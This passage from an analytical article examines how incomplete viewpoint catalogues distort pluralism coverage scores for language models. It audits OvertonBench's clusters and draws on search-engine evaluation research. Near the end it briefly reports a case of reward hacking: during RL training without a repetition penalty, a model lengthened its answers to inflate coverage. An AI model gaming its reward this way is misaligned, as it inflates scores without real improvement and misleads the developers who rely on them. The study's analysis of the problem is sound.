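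However, Sorensen and colleagues coded the answers themselves, and only for whether they had any content, so the 30% is not a rate of new viewpoints. Many people said that a perspective was missing without naming it, and others gave answers that didn't fit the framework of values, rights and duties. Independent judges would probably have accepted far fewer of the answers as new viewpoints.

The 91% is also less informative than it looks. Individual workers approved 97% of entries. If each had rejected 3% at random, all three would have approved the same 91% (0.97³). The workers agreed about quality barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.04), so their ratings are little help in finding the bad entries.

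The second check also cannot show that the lists serve every group equally well. Differences between groups were not significant after correcting for the number of tests, but many groups were small. The 14 people aged 65 or over reported a missing perspective 58% of the time, compared with 19% for the 38 people under 25. With so few people, this gap could be real or due to chance. Everyone in the second check was in the United States, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

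They also compared the dataset with a list that other people had written, the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Software found the 20 closest entries in the dataset for each of 41 rights in the declaration, and the researchers judged by hand whether any matched. They found matches for 40 rights. The exception was protection from interference with privacy, family, home and correspondence. The search probably missed a match, because ValuePrism does contain a right to privacy, for instance in a situation about declaring income to the tax office. Comparing a catalogue with a published list takes little work, but somebody should search the catalogue by hand for anything that seems to be missing. This comparison also drew on rights from all 31,000 situations, so it can't show that the list for any one situation is complete.

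### Why people overlook gaps

Psychologists have studied this difficulty with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault trees* reports that people in its experiments were "quite insensitive" to what researchers had left out. Later work found that when researchers remove a branch, people don't move all of its probability to "all other" causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) attributes much of this to availability, meaning that people judge by the causes that come to mind. An "other" box at the end of a list of viewpoints could go unused for the same reason.

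People with partial information can also feel fully informed. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. The two groups rated their information equally adequate, and those who had read only one side were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, versus 65).

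These participants knew nothing about the school beyond what they had read. By contrast, a resident who wants better evening buses can see that the list doesn't mention them, even without knowing what else is missing. The fresh-sample check should therefore include the question "Is your position here?" and never rely on "Is anything missing?" Reminding people that the list may be incomplete also helps, since *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that explicit cues make people less likely to overlook omissions.

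To measure how often people overlook a missing viewpoint, a builder can remove one on purpose. The builder shows the full list to 100 randomly chosen people and a list without viewpoint E, better buses first, to another 100. If 12 people in the first group choose E but only four in the second write it in, then about a third of the people who hold E reported that it was missing. At that rate, three people who can't find their view on the full list might represent about nine. The correction is rough, because the numbers are small and people with unusual views may be quicker to notice that theirs are absent.

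### Review by advocates and specialists

Advocates often know positions that a random sample would miss. Perhaps 0.3% of residents would object that closed streets sometimes lose their kerbs, which blind people can use to find their way. A fresh sample of 100 residents has a 26% chance of including anyone who would raise this objection. An organisation for blind people would probably mention it at the first meeting.

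People with extreme positions know how far a dispute extends. According to Singer and Couper, Schuman suggested talking to such groups on both sides before drafting questions on a controversial issue. The strictest position on abortion, for example, might forbid only ending a pregnancy, or it might also forbid preventing conception after unprotected sex, or even all contraception. Singer and Couper suggest that asking a random sample an open question could be a good alternative, since it would also show the positions in between. A catalogue builder should do both, because even a sample of several hundred may include nobody at either extreme.

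Specialists can also check the list. A transport planner may know arguments from other cities, and a lawyer can explain that two similar proposals need different legal powers. But a specialist may suggest a position that nobody in the stated population holds.

Review favours views backed by an organisation. Cyclists have campaign groups and shopkeepers have trade associations, but a night-shift worker who needs to park probably has neither. Reviewers can also gain from lengthening their own side of the list. If a cycling group persuades the builder to split viewpoint A into four, its side goes from one of five entries to four of eight.

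Reviewers should propose entries but not decide which ones are added. The builder can invite opposing sides, record who proposed what, divide every side's views at the same level of detail, and test each proposal in the next random survey. It also helps to ask advocates which of their own members disagree with them, since those members may hold positions that no organisation represents.

Language models can suggest whom to invite. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested a tool that used these models to voice absent perspectives in a student deliberation. Participants strongly agreed that it prompted discussion of what was missing, but one warned that it could be "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That participant wanted the tool to raise missing points instead of inventing people to represent them, which is also the safer way to use a model when checking a catalogue.

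### When to reopen the list

The builder should publish a list together with the conditions for reopening it. Otherwise, people can demand or refuse a revision depending on whether they like the score.

One condition for repeating the check should be a date, perhaps two years away, or six months for a question that is constantly in the news. The builder then repeats the check even if nothing obvious has changed.

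A new law or major event should bring the review forward. If a government gave councils the power to charge drivers for entry, many residents who had never considered charging would soon have an opinion about it. The builder can name in advance the kinds of event that would prompt an early review, such as a court ruling, a referendum or a serious accident on a closed street.

The last condition is a write-in rate above a stated level. The builder might check 100 random residents every six months and reopen the list if six or more hold a position missing from it. If the true share of such residents is 3%, this rule gives a false alarm about 8% of the time. If the share has risen to 10%, the rule detects the change 94% of the time, but at 5% only 38% of the time. Targeted groups need their own trigger, such as two drivers independently giving the same new position.

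Write-in rates can be compared only if the builder keeps the wording and the survey method the same. When Pew Research Center moved its surveys from telephone to online, trends tended to shift more on questions where people had volunteered answers such as "neither" over the phone. A jump in write-ins after a similar switch could come from the new format, so the builder should run both formats side by side once before concluding that opinion has changed.

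## A worked audit of OvertonBench

An outsider can learn a good deal about a catalogue's completeness without interviewing anyone if its builders publish detailed scores. OvertonBench, the benchmark that Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a useful case because its lists of viewpoints vary in length. It has 3 viewpoints on trans rights, 13 on gay conversion therapy and 19 on firing government workers.

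### How OvertonBench builds its lists

Fifteen of the 60 questions are about American politics and come from an earlier study of political slant in language models. The other 45 are about values and everyday life, such as whether family should always stick together. The researchers dropped political questions if people in a pilot study nearly all agreed, mostly chose a neutral stance, or had little interest in them.

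OvertonBench drew its 1,208 participants from Prolific, an online research panel, to match the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of the 60 questions, picked at random, so about 60 people answered each question (1,208 × 3 ÷ 60). Participants wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters and rated how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They then voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The first participants had no earlier statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. Those for the political questions came from the pilot study, and a language model wrote the rest.

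A modified form of the k-means algorithm then grouped people by their votes. This version can start a new cluster with a person whose votes are far from the centre of every existing cluster, and it merges clusters that are very similar. The researchers tried 54 combinations of settings for each question, including minimum cluster sizes of one, three and five people, and ran each combination from five random starting points. They kept the result with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the next nearest, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score across questions was 0.38, which they describe as moderate separation.

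The minimum cluster size sets how many people must hold a viewpoint for it to be listed. With 60 people, a minimum of five admits only viewpoints held by at least 8% of the sample, while a minimum of one can admit a viewpoint held by a single person. OvertonBench used the silhouette score to choose the settings separately for each question, so the sixty lists may differ in this minimum and in how finely they divide viewpoints. Moving someone into a cluster alone can also raise the average score even if their view isn't distinct, because a person alone scores zero by the usual convention, while someone who fits poorly in a large cluster can score below zero.

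Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the algorithm from Polis, a platform on which people vote on one another's statements, and they cite its practical record in its favour. But Polis has little record with long lists. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the software can sort people into only two to five groups. Of the 114 conversations with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two. Because of this limit, the low counts don't show that the public has few viewpoints, and Polis's success is little evidence that the adapted algorithm works for a list of 13 or 19 viewpoints.

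The number of groups also depends on how they are calculated. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated them from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim that either number is more accurate.

### The scores

The eight models date from around early 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that average coverage, adjusted for differences between questions, ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma's score differed reliably from the average. If a cluster counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, coverage rises to 0.69. A model that covered exactly one cluster on every question would have scored 0.17.

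In June 2026 the project's leaderboard still listed only these eight models. For three later ones, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated the answers to the fifteen political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini, the best of the original eight on those questions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) reports 0.44 for GPT-5.4 when prompted to give several perspectives. That study used an adjusted version of the benchmark and a different judge, so its figure isn't comparable with the human-rated scores.

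An automated judge makes new ratings unnecessary, but it scores later models against the original clusters, so any viewpoint missing from those clusters or wrongly included among them affects the later models' scores too.

### Working out the cluster sizes

For each political question, Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish every model's plain coverage and prevalence-weighted coverage. The weighted figure is the share of participants who belong to the covered clusters, so readers can work out the sizes of some clusters from the two figures.

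On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of the 13 clusters and had a weighted score of 0.820. GPT-4.1 covered 3 and scored 0.836, and o4-mini covered 5 and scored 0.869. Each extra cluster adds about 0.016, which is one of the 61 people. The two clusters Claude covered hold 50 people (0.820 × 61), and the other 11 clusters hold the remaining 11 people, one each.

These sizes and the estimates that follow are inferred from the published scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not report them. We can check the method on a question about carbon emissions, where the scores imply 61 people, with one cluster of 49 and another of 3. The researchers' conference poster shows clusters of 49, 3 and 8 for the same question, a total of 60, which is one fewer than the scores imply. The full results include a fourth cluster, apparently the remaining person, which the poster omits. As a result,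 o4-mini's coverage on this question is 0.33 on the poster and 0.25 in the paper.

The same method gives a minimum number of singletons for other questions. The last column shows the number of singletons divided by the number of people, which is the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share.

| Question | People | Clusters | Clusters of one person | Estimated unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing government workers | 59 | 19 | At least 12 | At least 20% |
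| Gay conversion therapy | 61 | 13 | At least 11 | At least 18% |
| Russia as an ally | 59 | 8 | At least 4 | At least 7% |
| Death penalty | 61 | 9 | At least 4 | At least 7% |
| Trans rights | 58 | 3 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Carbon emissions | 61 | 4 | 1 | 1.6% |

The estimates treat the participants as a random sample, but members of an online panel aren't one, even when their demographics match the country's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have released their dataset, so anyone can count the exact cluster sizes.

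### Thirteen viewpoints on conversion therapy

If every cluster is a real viewpoint, the list for conversion therapy is far from complete. The next participant would have at least an 18% chance of adding to it. The small-sample version of Chao1 estimates a total of 40 viewpoints if one of the two larger clusters has exactly two members, and 67 if both have at least three. Either way, the list would contain at most about a third of all viewpoints.

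The algorithm may instead have counted outliers as separate viewpoints. Some participants may have voted on only ten statements, so a couple of careless votes or misread statements could make a person look unlike everybody else. Someone who shares the majority's view of conversion therapy might also look like an outlier because they voted differently on a side issue, such as how much say parents should have. If so, only two of the 13 listed viewpoints are real, and the estimate of 40 or more is meaningless.

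The ratings offer some independent evidence, because the algorithm grouped people by their votes alone. If neither of the two larger clusters is a single person, the scores imply that all eight models covered both, so the members of each gave every model's answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. For an average that high, at least half the members must have given a 4 or a 5. The 11 people in clusters of their own gave a 4 or a 5 in only 10 of their 88 ratings, and none of them gave one to Claude's answer. If they had been ordinary members of the larger clusters, the chance that none of them would give Claude's answer a 4 or a 5 would have been at most 1 in 2,048 (0.5¹¹).

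Stray votes alone therefore don't explain the singletons. But the 11 people might share a single minority position, and the algorithm might have scattered them because it had too few votes to connect them. Two people who each vote on ten statements picked at random from sixty have fewer than two in common on average. If the 11 do share a position, the list should have three entries and no singletons, and the estimated unseen share would fall from 18% to zero. Some of the 11 may also be people who give every answer a low rating.

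The best way to decide is to read what the 61 people wrote. Two judges who haven't seen the clusters could sort the responses by policy and main reason:

- If the 11 singletons give 11 different positions, the clusters are real and many more viewpoints are probably missing.
- If most of them repeat what members of the larger clusters wrote, the algorithm has mistaken outliers for viewpoints.
- If they mostly agree with one another, the algorithm has split one viewpoint into many.

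Some responses may be too short to place, and the researchers would have to ask those people which description fits them. Recruiting more participants would also help. If a viewpoint has 2% support, 60 more people would have a 70% chance of including someone else who holds it, whereas a person who stands out because of careless votes is unlikely to match any of them. Running the algorithm again on the same votes is weaker evidence, since the same odd votes could isolate the same people every time.

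Wu and Bodhwani recommend keeping a record of who validated each viewpoint, which OvertonBench also lacks. The participants supplied the opinions, but the published method includes no step in which anyone judges whether a cluster is a viewpoint.

### Three viewpoints on trans rights

The list for trans rights looks much more complete by the same measures. Its clusters hold 47, 10 and 1 of the 58 participants. The estimated unseen share is under 2%, and the Chao1 estimate is three clusters in total, the number already found. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only one singleton, but the data show no sign of a long tail of rare views.

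The list may still be coarse. One entry covers 47 people, 81% of the participants. They might disagree about school sports or medical treatment for minors but never have voted on a statement that divided them. Neither estimate can detect this, because both are calculated from the existing clusters.

OvertonBench also lists four times as many viewpoints on conversion therapy as on trans rights. The algorithm's settings were chosen separately for each question, so the difference could mostly reflect how finely it divided the views, and we can't conclude that Americans have four times as many views on conversion therapy.

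Only one of the eight models, Llama 3.3, got an average rating of at least 4 from the cluster of 47, and this has several possible explanations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in majority clusters may be noisier, and note that people with the same viewpoint can disagree about whether an answer represents it. The same pattern would also appear if the cluster mixed several viewpoints, or if most of its members disliked the other seven models' answers.

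Sorting the written responses by policy and main reason would help here too. If nearly all of the 47 give the same reason, the list is close to complete at that level of detail. If they give five or six, the list is only coarse, and someone should recalculate the unseen share from the finer list, which might well contain singletons.

### What one-person clusters do to the scores

Whether the 11 singletons on conversion therapy count as viewpoints makes an enormous difference to the scores on that question.

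| Model | Clusters covered, out of 13 | Coverage | Coverage without singletons | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3-27B | 2 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

For the same answer and the same ratings, Claude's coverage is 0.15 (2 ÷ 13) with the singletons included and 1.00 (2 ÷ 2) without them. All eight models tie when the singletons are excluded, so the ranking on this question depends entirely on which singletons rated which answers 4 or 5. o4-mini comes first because three singletons gave its answer a 4 or a 5.

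The higher figure may not be fairer. If the 11 people hold 11 real viewpoints, Claude's answer represents none of them, and dropping the singletons would hide that failure.

Singletons can also raise a score. On the question about Russia as an ally, Claude scored 0.50 by covering four of eight clusters, but those four contain only 4 of the 59 participants. Llama 4 Maverick also scored 0.50, and the clusters it covered contain 51 participants. Without singletons, Claude's score would be zero. An evaluator therefore can't correct for singletons by adding the same amount to every score.

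A single participant affects the score even more when a question's catalogue is short. The singleton on trans rights is a third of that question's catalogue, and none of the eight models satisfied that person, so none could have scored above 0.67 on the question. Because every question has equal weight in the overall average, this participant affects a model's overall score more than four times as much as any one singleton on conversion therapy.

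### The researchers' defences

Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that participants define the clusters themselves through their votes. This is an advantage over clustering texts by their embeddings, which groups opinions by a language model's measure of similarity. But the participants didn't choose the minimum cluster size or decide how different someone's votes had to be to start a new cluster. The researchers also didn't ask people in one-person clusters whether they thought their view was distinct.

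The voting patterns are better evidence. Participants approved of 85% of the statements written by other members of their own cluster and disapproved of 6%. For statements written by outsiders, the figures were 49% and 38%. The algorithm groups people who vote alike, but it doesn't have to put the person who wrote a statement in the group that approves of it, so the comparison isn't merely circular. It supports the larger clusters but not the singletons, who have no fellow members to agree with and whom the researchers leave out of the 85%. The 49% is also fairly high for people who supposedly hold different viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues attribute it to subtle differences between similar positions, but it could equally mean that the algorithm sometimes split one position in two.

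They also say that larger clusters get only slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.25) and that very small clusters are rare. But on the fifteen political questions, the published scores imply that at least 43 of the 144 clusters, or 30%, contain one person.

The prevalence-weighted score is OvertonBench's strongest defence. On conversion therapy, the 11 singletons make up 85% of the plain score's denominator but only 18% of the weighted score's. Across all sixty questions, the eight models' weighted scores average 0.48, and pooling the models raises this to 0.77. The finding that these models left many people poorly represented therefore doesn't depend on singletons, although any claim about how many distinct viewpoints the models missed still does.

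OvertonBench tests its rankings by lowering the average rating a cluster must give to count as covered, from 4.0 to 3.6 in steps of 0.1. The top three models stayed the same. But lowering the threshold can't change whether a one-person cluster counts as covered, because individual ratings are whole numbers, so a 4 passes at every threshold tested and a 3 fails. The test also keeps the list of viewpoints fixed, so it can't show how a different list would affect the rankings.

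An earlier version of the study offers a limited test of that. For a workshop paper, the researchers had 100 people answer political questions and grouped them by three preset stances (liberal, conservative and neutral). The highest score went to o4-mini. In the full study it came fifth and DeepSeek V3 came first, but most of the questions were new. On the fifteen political questions kept from the workshop paper, o4-mini still came first, even though the lists now averaged 9.6 clusters instead of three. Its lead on those questions survived a large change in grain, which is reassuring about first place but is little evidence about the other seven models.

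Someone could run a fuller test without new participants by recalculating the clusters for all sixty questions with minimum sizes of one, three and five, and publishing the three rankings side by side. Gelauff similarly recommends that people who run Polis conversations reanalyse the votes themselves once voting has closed.

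## What missing viewpoints do to coverage scores

Suppose a model's answer covers three of the six viewpoints in a catalogue, so its reported coverage is 0.50, but people hold three more viewpoints that the catalogue lacks. If the answer covers none of those three, its true coverage is 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. If it covers all three, its true coverage is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67.

To find these bounds for any catalogue, let R be the number of listed viewpoints, c the number of those that the answer covers, and M the number missing from the list. The answer includes somewhere between none and all of the missing viewpoints, so:

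c ÷ (R + M) ≤ true coverage ≤ (c + M) ÷ (R + M)

The bounds are M ÷ (R + M) apart, which is the missing share of the full list. This gap is the same for every model, so a high score is no more certain than a low one.

Nobody knows M, but an evaluator can estimate it. In the invented survey of 60 residents, the team heard nine viewpoints, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 10, with a 95% interval of 9 to 20. If an answer covers four of the nine, its reported coverage is 0.44. Its true coverage is between 0.40 and 0.50 if one viewpoint is missing, and between 0.20 and 0.75 if eleven are. Chao1 is usually too low, so an evaluator who published only the narrower range would probably be overconfident. For a benchmark with many questions, the evaluator can calculate both bounds for each question and average them.

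The bounds on prevalence-weighted coverage depend on how many people hold the missing viewpoints, and the number of those viewpoints doesn't matter. Let w be the reported weighted score and u the unseen share:

w × (1 − u) ≤ true weighted coverage ≤ w × (1 − u) + u

On OvertonBench, for example, the eight models' weighted scores averaged 0.48. If 10% of the population held viewpoints missing from the lists, that average would apply to only the other 90%, who would contribute 0.43 to the true figure. The true figure would therefore be between 0.43, if the answers represented none of the missing 10%, and 0.53, if they represented all of them. This calculation assumes that the weights of the listed viewpoints add up to 1, as they do when software assigns every participant to a group. If the builder instead includes people who fit no listed viewpoint in the total, a reported 0.48 is already the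 lower bound, and the upper bound is 0.58.

Spurious entries widen the range of possible true coverage. Suppose an answer covers three of the six listed viewpoints, and one of the six is a view nobody holds. If the answer got credit for that view, it covers 2 of the 5 real entries, or 0.40. If it didn't, it covers 3 of the 5, or 0.60. If the list also omits three real viewpoints, true coverage could be anywhere from 2 ÷ 8 to 6 ÷ 8, or 0.25 to 0.75.

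### Which way the error usually goes

Gaps in a catalogue inflate a model's score if the model covers a smaller share of the missing viewpoints than of the listed ones:

Reported coverage − true coverage = M ÷ (R + M) × (share of listed viewpoints covered − share of missing viewpoints covered)

If an answer covers three of six listed viewpoints and none of three missing ones, its reported score is 3/6, or 0.50. Its score against all nine viewpoints would be 3/9, or 0.33, so the reported score is too high by 0.17.

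Missing viewpoints are more likely to inflate a coverage score than to lower it, because models and catalogues tend to miss the same views. Catalogues usually miss a viewpoint because few people hold it or because its holders are hard to reach, and models are weakest on uncommon arguments, as Kim and colleagues found in a test on newspaper debates. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* found a similar pattern in creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for a rope, where models fell furthest behind people on the responses least like the others. Taking many candidate viewpoints from language models makes the problem worse, because the catalogue then favours what models already tend to write.

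Gaps can also make a score too low. A catalogue built only from street interviews might lack procedural objections that some people hold and a model would readily list, as GPT-5-mini did for proposed regulations.

### When rankings reverse

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models does better can still get the wrong answer.

| | Listed viewpoints covered, out of 6 | Missing viewpoints covered, out of 3 | Reported coverage | True coverage |
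|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The order reverses because model B covers two more of the missing viewpoints than model A does, while A covers only one more of the listed ones. With three viewpoints missing, A would need a lead of at least four on the listed ones to be certain of staying ahead, and few models lead by that much on a list of six.

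Averaging coverage scores over many questions helps if the missing viewpoints favour different models on different questions, but not if one model is consistently better at covering the kind of viewpoint the catalogue's builder tends to miss.

A ranking of two models by average coverage can reverse even when both treat the missing viewpoints the same way. In this invented example, the catalogue for question 1 lacks two viewpoints, and neither model's answer includes them.

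| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, reported | 2 of 2 (1.00) | 1 of 5 (0.20) | 0.60 |
| Model D, reported | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 3 of 5 (0.60) | 0.55 |
| Model C, with the complete list | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 1 of 5 (0.20) | 0.35 |
| Model D, with the complete list | 1 of 4 (0.25) | 3 of 5 (0.60) | 0.43 |

When the list for question 1 had only two viewpoints, each was worth half of that question's score. Completing the list halves the value of each, so model C's advantage on question 1 no longer outweighs model D's on question 2. Rankings can therefore be wrong whenever some questions have much less complete lists than others.

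### Validity suffers too

An evaluator who relies on the catalogue will count a real but unlisted viewpoint as unsupported. Suppose models A and B give answers containing only positions that people really hold. All four of A's positions are in the catalogue, so its validity is 1.0. Only three of B's five are, so its validity is 0.60. B gets no coverage credit for the two viewpoints missing from the catalogue, and they also lower its validity.

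Errors in validity are easier to correct than errors in coverage, because the evaluator can read the unlisted positions in the answer. Some will reword existing entries, and the builder can ask a new random sample about the others, as with the proposal to charge drivers. But if a viewpoint is missing from both the catalogue and every model's answer, the evaluator has nothing to check.

### Incomplete answer keys for search engines

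Researchers who test search engines have worked with incomplete answer keys for decades. A test collection consists of documents, search topics, and an answer key that lists the documents relevant to each topic. Recall, the share of relevant documents that a system finds, corresponds to coverage. Precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, corresponds to validity.

Assessors can't read every document for every topic. In TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, they read only a pool of top results from participating systems, and the usual scoring method treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

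In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), Zobel concluded that TREC's comparisons between systems seemed reliable, but that recall was overestimated because assessors had probably missed many relevant documents. According to a summary by NIST, the extra relevant documents were spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. The even spread across systems helps explain why the rankings held. Uneven gaps across topics reversed the order of models C and D, so it is encouraging that TREC's rankings seemed to hold despite them.

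Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, tested how incomplete relevance judgments can be before rankings change. They deleted judgments at random from three TREC collections, each with 73 to 124 sets of search results, and rescored every set. They compared the new rankings with the originals using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, and treated rankings with a tau above 0.9 as equivalent. With three standard measures, average scores fell steadily as more judgments were deleted, and large deletions also changed the rankings.

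They also designed bpref, a measure that uses only judged documents and penalises a system for ranking irrelevant documents above relevant ones. Rankings by bpref stayed above 0.9 until about half the judgments were removed in the noisiest collection and about three-quarters in another.

When scoring validity, an evaluator can leave unlisted positions out of the calculation until somebody has checked whether people hold them. This doesn't help with coverage, which already ignores viewpoints missing from the list.

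Two differences make these results less reassuring for a catalogue of viewpoints. First, Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgments at random. If viewpoints went missing at random, validity would fall, but coverage would still be right on average because the number covered and the total would shrink in proportion. However, builders are more likely to miss rare viewpoints and those of people they didn't reach. Second, the TREC lists were much longer, averaging 61 to 95 relevant documents per topic. A catalogue of six viewpoints is about as short as the lists that remained after Buckley and Voorhees deleted 90% to 95% of the judgments. They caution that small numbers probably explain much of what happened with their smallest lists.

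Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues argue in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* that pooling is inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool, because assessors may never have read the documents that only those systems find. Zobel found no such bias in the TREC collections he studied. But a catalogue could easily have this bias if its builder took candidate viewpoints from particular language models, because a later model that produced a genuine viewpoint missing from the catalogue would get no credit for it.

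*Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a TREC project on Covid-19 research, notes that comparisons between systems are mostly stable if the systems have similar numbers of unjudged documents, but need more caution if one has many more than another. In the same way, an evaluator who sees that model B's answer has two unlisted positions and model A's has none can suspect the ranking before knowing whether anybody holds those two positions.

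Search researchers also use bounds. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes three ways to handle unjudged documents: treat them as irrelevant, remove them from the results, or report the lowest and highest scores they could produce. All three have drawbacks, but only the last shows readers how much is unknown.

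A language model can sometimes fill in missing relevance judgments. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, randomly removed relevant documents from the answer keys of three TREC collections and had models judge the documents that lacked judgments. With 10% of the original judgments left, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached an average tau of 0.92 and a smaller model, Vicuña-7B, reached 0.87. But a model can judge a document's relevance mostly from its text, whereas it can't tell from a viewpoint's wording whether anybody holds it.

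In a presentation on test collections, NIST answered critics who consider recall unknowable by pointing out that the collections are for comparing systems, so the scores are relative. This defence doesn't apply to the claim that current models capture only a fraction of the Overton window, because that claim is about absolute coverage.

### How metrics from 2026 handle the reference

Mundada and colleagues evaluate answers using a method called PluralEval and a collection of about 1,200 Reddit threads called WildSCOPE. Software sorts similar claims from the comments into groups, and a language model then judges which groups an answer expresses.

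The paper's peer reviewers mostly praised it, but one objected that Reddit's users are skewed demographically and ideologically, with a heavy majority of men, and asked how this affected the results. Mundada and colleagues replied that Reddit provides natural, large-scale discussion and votes. They agreed to acknowledge the skew and describe their results as specific to the platform, and added that PluralEval can use other sources. These changes make the claim more accurate, but readers still can't tell how much the scores would change with a different population. The same reviewer complained that the method mostly treats an opinion from a few comments like a much more popular one. Weighting the score by prevalence would only partly address this, because the number of comments on Reddit is a poor guide to how common a view is elsewhere.

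PluralEval reports, as one of its main findings, that models covered fewer of the crowd's opinions when the user had revealed a belief. This finding is less vulnerable to gaps in the reference because it compares each model with itself on the same list. Missing viewpoints could explain the drop only if the models had replaced listed viewpoints with unlisted ones.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* adds a human baseline. For each book, the researchers used 1,000 reader reviews to define five perspectives, then scored human reviews they had held back. The held-back reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives on average. Sets of reviews written by models covered 28.5% to 51.6%, depending on the model and the prompt. The human score shows that a set of reviews could cover nearly all the perspectives, so the models' low scores were not due to an impossible list.

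But this kind of baseline can't reveal viewpoints missing from the list. All the human reviews came from the website Goodreads, so both the reference and the baseline leave out people who don't post there. Each book also had only five broad perspectives, so a large set of human reviews was likely to touch on nearly all of them.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* also uses a human baseline, but compares individual responses instead of categories. The researchers turned each response into an embedding and set a distance within which two responses count as a match. A human response is covered if at least one model output lies within that distance. They also measured the share of model outputs that matched at least one human response, a measure similar to validity. For comparison, they scored a separate set of human responses of the same size.

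| Task | Coverage by people | Coverage by models | People's responses that matched the reference | Models' responses that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Models scored higher than people in the last column because their outputs stayed closer to common human responses. Between 7% and 10% of the new human responses matched nothing in the reference. These figures resemble an unseen share, and they show how a model can score higher on validity by being conventional. When the researchers raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes outputs more varied, coverage rose and the share of matching outputs fell.

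The maximum distance that counts as a match affects coverage the way grain does. On the rope task, the models' coverage was 21% of the human figure when the researchers required close matches and 60% when they accepted looser ones. Dividing a model's score by a human baseline therefore doesn't remove the effect of grain.

These figures are weak evidence about contested questions, because the tasks were creative and the five models were small open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the gap in fan fiction may also exist because the human texts were excerpts from stories published online, while the models wrote complete short stories to order.

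### Coverage as a training reward

When developers reward a model for coverage during training, gaps in the reference list can change what the model writes as well as distort its score. In February 2026, Fu and colleagues published work in which they trained small models this way using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the perspectives in a reference list, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for its format.

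Under this reward, a perspective missing from the list earns no coverage points, however many people hold it. It also incurs no direct penalty, because the reward has no term for validity. The training therefore can't distinguish between a genuine viewpoint that the list lacks and one that the model invented.

Fu and colleagues took their reference from ValuePrism, the GPT-4 collection that many people had found incomplete when asked about their own views. Removing near-duplicates left some situations with only three or four perspectives. For those 3,284 situations, about 11% of the final dataset, they had another model, Qwen3-14B, write enough new perspectives to bring each total to five. People then reviewed and lightly edited the additions. Fu and colleagues call the entries "human reference perspectives", although models wrote them. Viewpoints that models tend to omit are therefore likely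 to be missing from the list, and training a model on the list would do little to make it include them.

When Fu and colleagues removed the reward points for avoiding repetition, their model's answers kept getting longer after about the twentieth training step. They interpret this as the model exploiting the reward by raising coverage artificially. When they restored those points, the length levelled off.

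They also tested the trained models on OvertonBench, whose viewpoints came from people. The table compares the results with those on prompts from their own dataset. The untrained models received a prompt asking for several perspectives.

| Model | Match with the reference in Fu and colleagues' dataset, out of 100 | Adjusted OvertonBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 27.3 | 0.337 |
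| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved Qwen3-8B's score by 73% on lists from the same source as the training data and by 27% on OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from people, so something it learned carried over. The trained model scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the dataset's own lists and slightly lower on OvertonBench. The tests use different scoring methods, which could account for some of these differences, but a model trained to cover one kind of list would produce the same pattern.

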